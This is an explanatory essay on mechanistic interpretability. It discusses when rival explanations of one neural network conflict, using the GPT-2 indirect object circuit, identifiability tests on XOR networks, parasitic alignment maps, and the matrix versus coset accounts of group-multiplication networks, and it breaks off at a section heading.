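# When mechanistic explanations of the same neural network disagree: what makes interpretability cumulative

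## When do two explanations of one neural network disagree?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by the computation inside it. Developers design a training process that adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, but they do not choose the steps the trained network uses to handle language or images, and mostly do not understand them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the parameters as implementing algorithms, with different parts of the network carrying out different steps. Researchers try to recover those algorithms by breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing it. When a test fails, they revise either the hypothesis or the way they divided up the network.

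Two teams can competently apply that procedure to the same network and still reach different explanations. Sometimes one of them is wrong, but the explanations may also answer different questions, or each may cover only part of what the network does. Telling these situations apart requires some vocabulary and a worked example.

### What a mechanistic explanation claims

A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. At each position in the text, the model keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, and its layers add to this list one after another. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers contain attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An attention head moves information between positions by computing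 weights over the current and earlier positions (its "attention") and adding a weighted mix of the information from them. An MLP transforms the numbers at each position separately. An activation is any number, or list of numbers, that one of these parts produces for a particular input.

Because the parts add their outputs together, researchers can treat the final state as roughly the sum of the input's own representation and one contribution from each part, and study one contribution at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this additive picture as central to mechanistic work. A component is any part that researchers can study or alter separately, such as a neuron, a head or a layer. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations. A circuit is a subset of the components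 (or features) and the connections between them that an analyst claims produces a given behaviour.

A mechanistic explanation makes claims about which algorithm the network runs and which parts of the network carry out each step. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call these the "what" and the "where" in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*.

### The indirect object circuit

The field's stock example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which set out to explain how GPT-2 small completes one kind of sentence. GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. The paper measures success by the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Across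 100,000 such sentences, the difference averages 3.56, and the right name scores higher 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

They proposed that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one left over. They located this algorithm in 26 of the 144 attention heads. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend back to the first "John" and mark the repetition. Induction Heads, which use the output of Previous Token Heads, also mark it, through a different mechanism. At the end of the sentence, S-Inhibition Heads, where S stands for the subject "John", read that mark and make the later Name Mover Heads attend less to "John". The Name Mover Heads then copy whichever name they attend to, which is now mostly "Mary".

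Two other groups of heads fit this explanation less well. Negative Name Mover Heads lower the score of the name they attend to, which makes the right answer less likely. The team found Backup Name Mover Heads only when it started disabling parts of the circuit.

### Removing activations and swapping them

Ablation means removing a component's contribution and seeing what changes. The crude version sets the component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on the component's usual output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero ablation, so they switched to mean ablation, replacing a head's output with its average over sentences that use the same template but three unrelated names ("When Anna and Paul went to the store, Simon gave a drink to"). The average preserves information about the grammar but removes the information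 that a name repeats.

They then ablated all three Name Mover Heads at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although it should collapse if these heads do the copying. Other heads made up most of the loss, and the team named eight of them Backup Name Movers. This result is a problem for reading an ablation as a measurement of how much a component contributes, since the Name Movers would then contribute almost nothing.

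An interchange intervention replaces a component's activation with the one it produces on another input. Many papers call this activation patching, although Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that this term also covers replacement by zeros or noise. For example, the sentence about the store can be paired with one in which Mary does the giving: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". A researcher runs the model on this second sentence and saves the outputs of the four S-Inhibition Heads. The researcher then runs the model on the original sentence, overwrites those four outputs with the saved ones, and lets the later layers compute as usual. If these heads carry the information about which name to avoid, the model should now favour "John". It did in Wang and colleagues' version of this experiment, where the average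 logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16.

An interchange can also show what kind of information a component carries, which an ablation does not. Wang and colleagues built partner sentences that reversed only the position of the repeated name, or only its identity. Reversing position alone changed the logit difference to −0.99, and reversing identity alone changed it to 1.77. So the heads pass on both where the repeated name stood and which name it was, and position has the larger effect. The sum 2.31*p* + 0.99*t* approximates all the results, with a mean error of 7% of the baseline score. Here *p* (position) and *t* (identity) are 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and *t* is 0 for an unrelated name.

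### Scoring a whole circuit

To test a circuit as a whole, researchers ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour survives. The usual measure is faithfulness, here in the form that Mueller and colleagues use:

faithfulness = (circuit score − fully ablated score) / (full model score − fully ablated score)

The score is typically the logit difference. A faithfulness of 0 means the circuit scores no better than a network with every component ablated, and 1 means it matches the full model.

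Wang and colleagues reported a difference rather than this ratio. The full model scores 3.56 and the circuit scores 0.46 less, or 3.10. If the fully ablated network favours neither name and scores 0, faithfulness is (3.10 − 0) / (3.56 − 0), or 0.87. If the ablated network scored 0.50 instead, the same circuit's faithfulness would be 2.60 / 3.06, or 0.85. The ratio can also exceed 1, because a circuit that omits components that suppress the right answer can score higher than the full model. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports a faithfulness of 1.486 for circuits that an automated method found for the same task.

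A high faithfulness score is weaker evidence for an explanation than it seems. Wang and colleagues also tested a naive circuit without the Backup and Negative heads, and it scored within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the fuller circuit they proposed. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) examines the problem more systematically by comparing circuits of equal size, built by editing reference circuits. In some cases, a circuit gets a higher faithfulness score than the known mechanism but reproduces substantially less of the model's behaviour on held-out inputs.

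### Four kinds of apparent disagreement

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations of one network incompatible only if they share a goal and a kind of simplification but describe different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of it. This strict definition excludes three common situations in which published explanations look different.

Explanations can describe a network at different levels. "The model discards the repeated name" and "four heads in layers 7 and 8 lower the Name Movers' attention to 'John'" describe the same process, the second in more detail. A third explanation might describe the same activations as combinations of features, without mentioning heads. All three can be true together. But the coarse description is false if nothing in the detailed one discards a repeated name, so explanations at different levels may still conflict, even though we can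 presume they are compatible.

Explanations can also concern different behaviours. Another well-known circuit in GPT-2 small completes spans of years, where the end year must be later than the start year. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared it with the indirect object circuit and found essentially no overlap in heads or in what the heads do, as should be expected for two different tasks. The situation is less clear when two teams believe they are studying the same behaviour. Mueller and colleagues point out that the choice of partner sentence partly defines the task. If the partner swaps in a random name, the experiment tests how the model picks Mary over that name rather than over John.

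A later explanation can fill a gap in an earlier one. GPT-2 small sometimes gets these sentences wrong, and Zhang and colleagues found that the 2022 circuit mostly does not make the same mistakes. On 26,000 new sentences, the model made 225 errors. The circuit reproduced 14.2% of those errors, while agreeing with 99.3% of the model's correct answers. Zhang and colleagues then searched for omitted heads to add to the circuit. An extension with 63 additions, each a head at a particular position in the sentence, reproduced 75.1% of the errors, while agreement on the correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random extensions with matching structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors.

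The additions are compatible with the old account. In one of the routes that Zhang and colleagues traced, information about the object being given (a bone, say) reaches the S-Inhibition Heads through heads that the 2022 circuit left out, and distorts their signal. When the team passed only this distorted signal to the original circuit's Name Movers, the circuit picked the wrong name on 120 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. The 2022 heads still do the jobs that Wang and colleagues described, but with worse input. The two accounts would conflict only if the 26 heads were meant to be the entire mechanism, and Wang and colleagues had listed gaps, including the role of the MLPs.

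Of the four kinds of disagreement, only incompatible explanations are real contradictions. The position signal is a small, clear example. Wang and colleagues showed that the S-Inhibition Heads pass on where the repeated name first appeared, but did not show how the network encodes that position. They guessed that it uses the distance between the two mentions of the name. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. The autoencoder's features in layer 5 suggested that the signal instead depends only on where the name stands relative to the word "and". Both proposals concern the same behaviour and the same heads, and they cannot both be complete accounts of the signal.

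The test used activations from sentences identical to the originals except that "alongside" replaced "and". Every name stays in the same position, so any account based purely on position or distance predicts no effect. The 2024 paper used the result to reject a general position code, and the same reasoning counts against the distance guess. Most contradictions are harder to settle. Méloux and colleagues showed by enumeration in very small networks that the usual criteria can accept many incompatible explanations at once. Theorists of textual interpretation have long faced a similar problem, since rival readings of a text can each account for all of its words.

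### When findings are cumulative

Findings are cumulative when later work can rely on them, correct them or absorb them, not merely add to them. This suggests testing any mechanistic explanation by whether a later team can reuse it, whether they can show that it is wrong, and whether a better account can explain what it got right.

Merullo and colleagues looked for evidence that a model reuses components across tasks. They note that if it handled every task in its own way, a circuit for each task would leave researchers no better off than having the raw network. In the larger GPT-2 medium, they found the indirect object circuit again, with minor differences. They then studied a task in which the model reads about several coloured objects and has to name the colour of one. About 78% of the most important heads (25 of 32) were common to both tasks, though they admit that they have no exact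 way to measure overlap, and the figure depends on the threshold for counting a head as important. Their intervention on the colour task provides stronger evidence of reuse. The model was only 49.6% accurate on this task, and its inhibition heads were active but sent a noisy signal. When the team adjusted four heads to behave as they do in the indirect object task, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the later heads changed as the 2022 account predicts.

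An explanation can be shown wrong only if it makes specific claims. Wang and colleagues published a list of heads, the positions at which each one matters, and a procedure for ablating the rest, so Zhang and colleagues could rerun the circuit four years later on new sentences. Wang and colleagues also tested the circuit themselves. If the circuit is complete, removing the same heads from it and from the full model should leave the two with similar scores. The circuit passed this test when heads were removed at random, but a search for the worst cases found sets of heads whose removal drove the two scores apart by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Wang and colleagues also speculated that the Negative Name Movers help the model hedge its predictions, but they proposed no experiment that could have counted against this.

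A year later, *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gave a better account of those heads by studying one of them, head 10.7, on ordinary web text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that word and lowers its score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", it lowers the score of a second "love". By the paper's measure, this rule accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect. It also explains what Wang and colleagues saw in 2022 as a special case. In the indirect object task, the name that earlier heads copy is the right answer, so a head that suppresses copies appears to work against the model. The speculation about hedging is also fairly well supported, since the suppression makes the model less overconfident.

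The same rule explains part of the puzzle about the Name Movers. Ablating them leaves head 10.7 with less copying to suppress, so it stops lowering the model's score for "Mary". McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the compensation in this task to the two Negative heads and conclude that the Backup heads compensate by some other mechanism.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue for a single explanation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. An ablation tests only one strength of disturbance, so it cannot distinguish a component that switches on when an upstream signal is damaged from one that opposed the signal all along. They therefore varied the strength on a scale λ, from 1 (the signal is intact) through 0 (the signal no longer distinguishes the two inputs) to −1 (the signal is reversed), and measured a downstream component's contribution to the answer at each value. The contribution of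 a component that switches on would stay flat and then rise. In the 2022 circuit, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach instead follow a straight line, *own* + *γλ*, where *own* is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the signal and *γ* is a fixed slope. The slope is negative for all seven, which means that these heads oppose the signal even in the undamaged model and that ablation only removes this opposition.

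On this account, "backup" is a misleading name for such heads, although the answer does survive the loss of the Name Movers. It is less clear whether Ahmad and colleagues also contradict McDougall and colleagues, who counted several mechanisms of compensation. A straight line describes how strongly a head responds to a lost signal, while copy suppression describes what the head reads and writes. Two heads could respond along the same kind of line for quite different reasons. Some of the dispute probably arises because the two groups describe the heads at different levels.

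## Can the usual tests single out one explanation?

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux and colleagues applied the term to mechanistic explanations, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that satisfies a fixed set of criteria. Nobody can check this directly for GPT-2 small, because its 144 attention heads alone form more than 10^43 subsets. So the team trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation, and applied the field's usual tests to the candidates.

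### Two search strategies and their tests

Some researchers find a circuit first and then work out what its parts do, a strategy that Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what". They test the circuit by measuring its circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit, run alone, gives a different answer from the full network. Unlike the faithfulness ratio, circuit error doesn't depend on how strongly the network favours its answers.

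One way to test an interpretation is to look for a consistent mapping, which translates ranges of a neuron's activation into values of a variable in the proposed algorithm. For instance, anything above 0.5 might count as 1 and anything below as 0. The mapping is consistent if running the network for a step and then translating the result always gives the same value as translating first and then running the algorithm for a step. If an analyst reads a neuron as an AND gate, its activation has to translate to 1 exactly when both of its inputs translate to 1.

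Other researchers start from a candidate algorithm and search the network for a place where it might run ("what-then-where"). This gives them a mapping from the algorithm's variables to the network's activations, which they test with interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). They pick two inputs, a base and a source, and run the algorithm on the base input but give one variable the value it has on the source input. They then run the network on the base input, replacing the activations mapped to that variable with those from the source input. IIA is the share of such trials in which the network's output matches the algorithm's, so a score of 1 means that every swap had the predicted effect. In large networks, researchers estimate the score from a sample of input pairs. They often find the location with distributed alignment search, which learns the mapping by gradient descent, the method also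 used to train the network.

### XOR by hand

The function XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. One way to compute it is (A OR B) AND (A NAND B), where NAND is 0 only if both inputs are 1. Another is ((NOT A) AND B) OR (A AND (NOT B)).

| A | B | A OR B | A NAND B | AND of these two | (NOT A) AND B | A AND (NOT B) | OR of these two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
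| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The bold columns are the same, so no test of outputs can tell the two algorithms apart, but an interchange can. With (0, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping the source's OR value into the OR/NAND algorithm gives 1 AND 1, so the output changes to 1. In the other algorithm, both intermediate values are 0 for both inputs, so swapping them changes nothing. This difference does not rule out one network passing the interchange test for both algorithms.

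A small network built by hand shows that both algorithms can score an IIA of 1, in different layers. Its neurons output either 0 or 1. The three neurons in the first hidden layer compute A OR B, A NAND B, and a copy of A. In the second hidden layer, neuron R is on when OR and NAND are on and the copy of A is off, and neuron S is on when all three are on. R therefore equals (NOT A) AND B, and S equals A AND (NOT B). The output is 1 if R or S is on. Replacing the values of the OR and NAND neurons with their values from another input has exactly the effects that the first algorithm predicts. Doing the same to R and S has exactly the effects that the second predicts.

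In this case, a fuller explanation can include both algorithms. The network computes OR and NAND, then splits the result according to A. But an analyst who had tested only one would have a perfect score and no reason to look for the other.

### What the enumeration found

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, with a little noise added to the inputs. They first searched for circuits and found 85 with a circuit error of zero. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, for a total of roughly 45,500 pairs of circuit and interpretation. They then searched the network for places where either of the two algorithms in the table reached an IIA of 1. Counting only minimal mappings (those without superfluous neurons), they found 159, with several for each algorithm.

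One circuit can have hundreds of interpretations, mostly because researchers can choose which activations count as 0 and which as 1. Suppose a neuron adds A and B, so that its activation is about 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if activations near 1 count as 1, but an AND gate if they count as 0. Requiring consistency with the gates further along rules out some of these choices, but evidently leaves many.

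The count of 85 is complete for this network because the team checked every subnetwork. The other two counts are lower bounds. The interpretations include only gates with values of 0 and 1, although the paper's definition of a mapping also allows variables with more values. The 159 mappings cover only two of the many possible algorithms for XOR and leave out every mapping that is not minimal.

However, two explanations count as incompatible here if they differ in a single gate or connection, so a human reader would probably group many of the 45,500 together. The counts are good evidence that more than one explanation passes the tests, but weak evidence of how much those explanations differ.

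The number of explanations grew with the size of the network and fell when one network had to learn several functions. The fall may be because a network that reuses its neurons for several functions has fewer spare ways to compute each one. The team also trained a larger network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They could not do a full enumeration for that network, so they did only part of the analysis, but again several circuits passed.

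### Why not choose the sparsest circuit?

One remedy is to prefer the circuit with the fewest parts, which would rule out most of the 85. Researchers already value small circuits because people can understand them.

In the hand-built network, the sparsest circuit is unique but still wrong about R. It keeps three hidden neurons, OR, NAND and R, and removes the copy of A and neuron S by setting both to zero. Without the copy of A to switch it off, R comes on whenever OR and NAND are both on, so R computes XOR by itself and the output repeats it. The circuit error is therefore zero. No smaller circuit would work, because a single first-layer neuron cannot carry enough information for XOR. But on the input (1, 0), R is on in the circuit and off in the intact network, where S turns the output on instead.

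Removing parts of a network can change what the remaining parts do without this showing in the network's answers. A similar problem occurs on a larger scale in the indirect object circuit, where the naive version without the Backup and Negative heads came closer to the full model's score than the fuller circuit did. There is also no general reason for training to produce the smallest possible mechanism.

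Even when the sparsest circuit describes the network correctly, sparsity can at most identify where the computation happens. Several circuits can tie for the smallest size, and each still needs an interpretation. One could also prefer the simplest algorithm, but which one is simplest depends on what counts as a gate. The OR/NAND version of XOR needs three gates and the other version five if every NOT counts, but both need three if negating an input doesn't count.

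### Flexible maps can fit almost any algorithm

In the XOR experiments, researchers read variables from individual neurons or small groups of them. Larger networks usually spread information over many neurons, so researchers first apply an alignment map, which converts a layer's activations into a new list of numbers. They then assign the algorithm's variables to entries in that list. To perform an interchange, they apply the map to the base and source activations, replace the relevant base entries with the source entries, and convert the result back into activations, so the map must be reversible.

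Most studies use only rotations of the activation space, which are a simple kind of linear map. But causal abstraction, the theory behind IIA, does not require linearity. It requires only that interventions on the network and on the algorithm have matching effects. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if any reversible map is allowed. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network perfectly, given five assumptions:

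- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable in the algorithm its own.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues show that the assumption about different activations almost surely holds for transformers with random initial parameters, if one ignores rounding. The assumption about outputs can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce every token.

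The proof relies on every input leaving a distinct trace in the activations. From these traces, a sufficiently flexible map can identify which inputs the swapped entries came from, compute the algorithm's answer for that combination, and translate it back into an activation that makes the network give this answer. In effect the map contains the algorithm, and the network supplies only a record of its input and a way of producing outputs. That is very little to base a claim about the network's mechanism on. Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as a form of extreme overfitting.

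A proof that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it, so they also trained some. In one task, a small network is given two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the pairs are alike: both matching or both non-matching. One natural algorithm computes "first two equal" and "last two equal" and compares the results. With rotations, its IIA dropped substantially in the third layer, which would suggest that the network holds these two variables in its earlier layers. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so there was no longer evidence of where the network holds them. The most flexible map reached over 80% even on a network with random parameters. However, an algorithm that only copies the first object stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the non-linear map was too small, so in practice the proof's claim about "any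 algorithm" still has limits.

They also returned to the indirect object task, using models from the open Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The candidate algorithm had one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learn the task. Yet non-linear maps could align the algorithm with models of every size, and the fit was perfect for untrained models. For the largest model, which starts to master the task around training step 3,000, an eight-layer map gave near-perfect scores throughout training. Linear maps came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

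These experiments go further than the theorem, which assumed a network that solves the task. A language model with random parameters has no mechanism for picking out indirect objects, so a perfect score for such a model has to come from the map.

When the test sentences used names that did not occur in training, the non-linear map failed and IIA was low. A map that had captured a real mechanism should have worked on new names, so this kind of test can expose a map that scores well by memorising. But the same maps did generalise to unseen sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary split between training and test data would not have caught the problem. Researchers have to think about which kind of new input a fake alignment would fail on.

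### Do toy networks prove anything about large ones?

A sceptic can fairly object that many explanations fit XOR because it has only four distinct inputs (ignoring the noise) and two possible outputs. A language model has to respond sensibly to an enormous range of text, so a wrong explanation has far more opportunities to fail. The drop in the number of explanations when a network learns several functions supports this objection.

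This objection partly fails because the criteria make no reference to size, so one small counterexample is enough to show that passing them does not guarantee a unique explanation. Anyone who thinks they do single out one explanation in large networks needs to say what changes with scale. But the counterexample cannot show how often the problem arises in a language model. Larger networks allowed more explanations, while networks that performed more tasks allowed fewer, and nobody has measured which trend is stronger in a very large model that performs many tasks.

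The problem is worse at scale because the tests are more lenient. The XOR study accepted only perfect scores and could check them on every input. Work on language models uses samples of inputs and accepts imperfect scores, such as the indirect object circuit's 87% of the logit difference. On the same network, any explanation that passes a strict test also passes a more lenient version, and others may pass too.

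The Pythia results concern language models, but they depend on non-linear maps that few researchers use. Using only linear maps does not fully solve the problem, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. They begin with a thought experiment about a language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. The model is given an extra neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. An alignment map then defines a new direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb's number. An interchange along the new direction reads gender from the idle neuron and, as a side effect, pushes the verb towards singular or plural. The test would then support the false claim that the model uses the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are".

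They call such a combination a parasite feature. It requires one direction that separates the inputs into two groups and another that steers the output, even if the model never connects the two. They prove that a linear map can always connect the two directions if, roughly, the inputs cluster tightly enough along the separating direction compared with their distance from the point where the output changes. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations.

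The experiments used a map that rotates the activations and then applies an unconstrained linear transformation to two of the resulting coordinates, which makes it only slightly more flexible than a rotation. In the billion-parameter model Pythia-1b, this map was enough to make the subject's gender control the verb's number. The harm is limited because no researcher would propose that mechanism.

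The other case is more worrying because the hypothesis was a serious one. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark includes the hypothesis that a model adding two-digit numbers keeps a variable for carrying the one. If so, replacing the carry in 27 + 64, which is 1, with the carry in 18 + 11, which is 0, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations cannot find such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that gets over 99% of these sums right. But the slightly more flexible map found one that passed the interchange test.

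*Parasite Features* gives several reasons to think that this variable is spurious. The team moved the model's activations to points across the two-dimensional plane that the map had found, and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with a carry separated from sums without one along one diagonal, but the answer changed by ten along the perpendicular diagonal. By contrast, in a genuine case (a verb agreeing with its subject in number), the inputs already lay in the regions that produce their outputs. The same kind of map could also use the carry signal to change answers by amounts other than ten, and those changes have nothing to do with carrying.

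The ablation evidence is less clear. Removing the plane lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. The loss is tiny, but slightly larger than a random plane would typically cause. Even a small loss would not prove that the network doesn't use the plane, since removing the Name Mover Heads also did little damage. I think the ablation is weaker support than the geometry, which I see little reason to doubt here.

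These results don't rule out a carry variable in Llama, which could hold one in a non-linear form. Parasitic alignments are also a somewhat different problem from non-identifiability, because even a unique alignment could be parasitic. But they make non-identifiability worse, since every such pair of directions supports one more explanation that the test should have rejected. The results also answer much of the objection about toy networks, at least for IIA, because the model has eight billion parameters and the maps are linear.

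### Restricting the maps

The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) raised a version of this problem. They argued that, on a naive view of what it takes to run a program, almost any physical object runs almost any program. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept that this threatens causal abstraction too if every translation is allowed. They define implementation relative to a permitted class of translations, which leaves open which class to permit.

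Linear maps are the usual choice, partly because later parts of the network can probably extract any information that a simple linear operation can. But allowing only linear maps can exclude real mechanisms. Small recurrent networks (networks that process a sequence one step at a time) sometimes store a sequence of symbols in a form that no linear map can untangle. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, though they note that some features of such models need more than one dimension. A researcher who permits only rotations may therefore miss a mechanism, but permitting even slightly more may lead them to invent one, as the two-dimensional map for addition shows.

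Another approach is to ask which changes of description preserve an explanation. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) consider explanations that read each concept from its own block of numbers. They prove that recoding the numbers within a block in any reversible way, and then reordering them, preserves every such explanation if we track which numbers belong to which concept. Any other recoding invalidates at least one of these explanations.

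Their example of a bad recoding is again XOR. Suppose two concepts each have one binary variable, X1 and X2, and we replace X1 with Y1 = X1 XOR X2 while keeping Y2 = X2. This loses no information, but setting X1 to 0 now requires copying the current value of Y2 into Y1, so a once simple intervention depends on the state of the network. The first concept also no longer has its own block, because reading it requires both Y1 and Y2.

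This result can show that two explanations differ only in notation, which removes some of the apparent disagreement. It does not establish whether an explanation was right, and it does not make the two decompositions of XOR equivalent. No reversible recoding can turn one pair of intermediate values into the other, because OR and NAND distinguish (0, 0) from (1, 1) but not (0, 1) from (1, 0), while the other pair distinguishes (0, 1) from (1, 0) but not (0, 0) from (1, 1).

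Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, accept that the usual strategies do not identify a unique explanation. They instead test whether two networks share an interpretation without first stating what it is. Méloux and colleagues discuss stricter criteria and the possibility that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict or control the network. Even that standard would have to be applied carefully to the carry variable, because the intervention controls the model's answers very well but appears to do so through a connection that the model does not use when it adds.

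## What happened when two teams explained the same small network differently?

Méloux and colleagues found competing explanations by listing every candidate. In 2023 and 2024, two teams arrived at competing explanations in the usual way, by studying trained networks and testing their ideas about them. Both teams used the same network design and the same task, multiplying elements of a finite group. The group is small enough for researchers to check every input, and it has a complete mathematical theory. Each team concluded that it had found the algorithm the networks used. A third team later worked out how the two explanations are related.

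### Permutations, cosets and representations

A group is a set of operations in which any two combine into a third and every operation has an inverse. The teams' main example was S5, the 120 permutations of five objects. Each permutation can be pictured as moving five cards among places 1 to 5 in a row. The product *xy* means doing *y*, then *x*. Given *x* and *y*, the network has to pick *xy* from the 120 permutations. There are 14,400 possible input pairs.

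Cosets are easier to see with four cards, which have 24 permutations. Six of these leave the card in place 4 where it is. Combining any two of the six gives one of the six, so they form a subgroup. If we follow each of them with a swap of places 1 and 4, we get the six permutations that move the card in place 4 to place 1. These form a coset, which is a shifted copy of the subgroup. The 24 permutations divide into four such cosets, according to where they send the card in place 4. They also divide into four cosets of a second kind, according to where the card that ends up in place 4 came from.

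A representation assigns a matrix to every permutation so that the matrix for *xy* is the matrix for *x* times the matrix for *y*. If we put three cards at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each of their six permutations is a rotation or reflection, which a 2 × 2 matrix can describe. For five cards, the obvious choice is the 5 × 5 matrices that reorder a list of five numbers. Reordering a list never changes its sum, so these matrices also act on the four-dimensional space of lists that sum to zero. This action is the standard representation of S5, and it is irreducible, meaning that it contains no smaller representation.

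S5 has seven irreducible representations. The sign representation assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. Multiplying the standard matrices by the sign gives a second four-dimensional representation, called standard-sign.

### The matrix account

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied networks with one hidden layer, which had 128 neurons in their main example. Each neuron has one number for every possible *x* and another for every possible *y*. It adds the two and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, an operation called ReLU. The output layer then multiplies the result by a weight for each candidate answer *z*:

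score(*z*) = bias(*z*) + sum over neurons of out(*z*) × ReLU[left(*x*) + right(*y*)]

They proposed that the network looks up the matrices ρ(*x*) and ρ(*y*) of some representation ρ and multiplies them to get ρ(*xy*). It then scores each candidate answer *z* by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(*xy*)ρ(*z*⁻¹), where *z*⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes *z*. The score is highest when *z* = *xy*, because the product is then the identity matrix, which has the largest trace. In the standard representation, the trace is one less than the number of cards the permutation leaves in place. A candidate's score is therefore one less than the number of cards that *z* and *xy* send to the same place. The right answer scores 4 and every other candidate scores 2 or less.

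Chughtai and colleagues gave extensive evidence for their explanation. In the main network, 119 neurons used only the standard representation, seven used only the sign, and two were never active. The traces of these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores. They also recovered the matrices ρ(*xy*) almost exactly from the hidden layer. When they removed the directions that carry the standard version of ρ(*xy*), the network's loss (its measure of error) rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing at random. Removing the directions for *x* alone and *y* alone had no effect. The main gap was in the middle step, since they did not show how neurons that only add and apply ReLU combine to multiply 4 × 4 matrices.

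### The coset account

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) recreated this setup and plotted the left values of one neuron. There were only a few distinct values, and each belonged to one coset of a subgroup. They then searched all 156 subgroups of S5 for the best match to each neuron. Across 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on the permutations of six objects, more than 99% of the neurons showed some concentration on cosets, and most were concentrated almost perfectly.

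One of their examples is a neuron that tests whether *xy* moves the card in place 5 to place 1. The card makes the trip in two stages, because *y* first moves it to some place *k* and *x* then moves it on. The neuron has these values:

| Place *k* | left(*x*), if *x* moves the card in place *k* to place 1 | right(*y*), if *y* moves the card in place 5 to place *k* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
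| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

Suppose *y* moves the card from place 5 to place 2, and *x* moves whatever is in place 2 to place 1. The values are −2 and 2, so they cancel and the neuron is inactive. If *y* moves the card to place 4 instead, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4. The neuron is active, and the card cannot end up in place 1. The values cancel only in the five matching combinations out of 25. In ten of the remaining combinations the sum is negative, so ReLU sets it to zero and the neuron is inactive there too. A second neuron with all the signs reversed is active for those ten.

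An active neuron therefore rules out the coset of permutations that move the card in place 5 to place 1, and the output layer lowers the scores of those permutations. There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of starting place and destination, and together they identify a single permutation. Stander and colleagues found that the networks also used other subgroups in the same way.

They argued that this account explains the earlier evidence too. If the network counts the cosets that *xy* and *z* share, it counts the cards that both send to the same place, and this count is the trace plus one. Both accounts therefore predict the correlation between scores and traces. They found no matrix products in the hidden layer except for the sign representation, where the two accounts coincide because the sign is a 1 × 1 matrix and the even permutations are a subgroup with two cosets.

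Their best evidence against the matrix account came from the output weights. Among neurons that tested for the same coset, these weights had an average correlation of 81.4%. Among neurons that used different subgroups of the same type, such as the permutations that fix place 1 and those that fix place 2, the average was −0.2%. Many of these neurons use the same representation, so the representation alone does not determine what a neuron contributes.

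### Deriving a joint account

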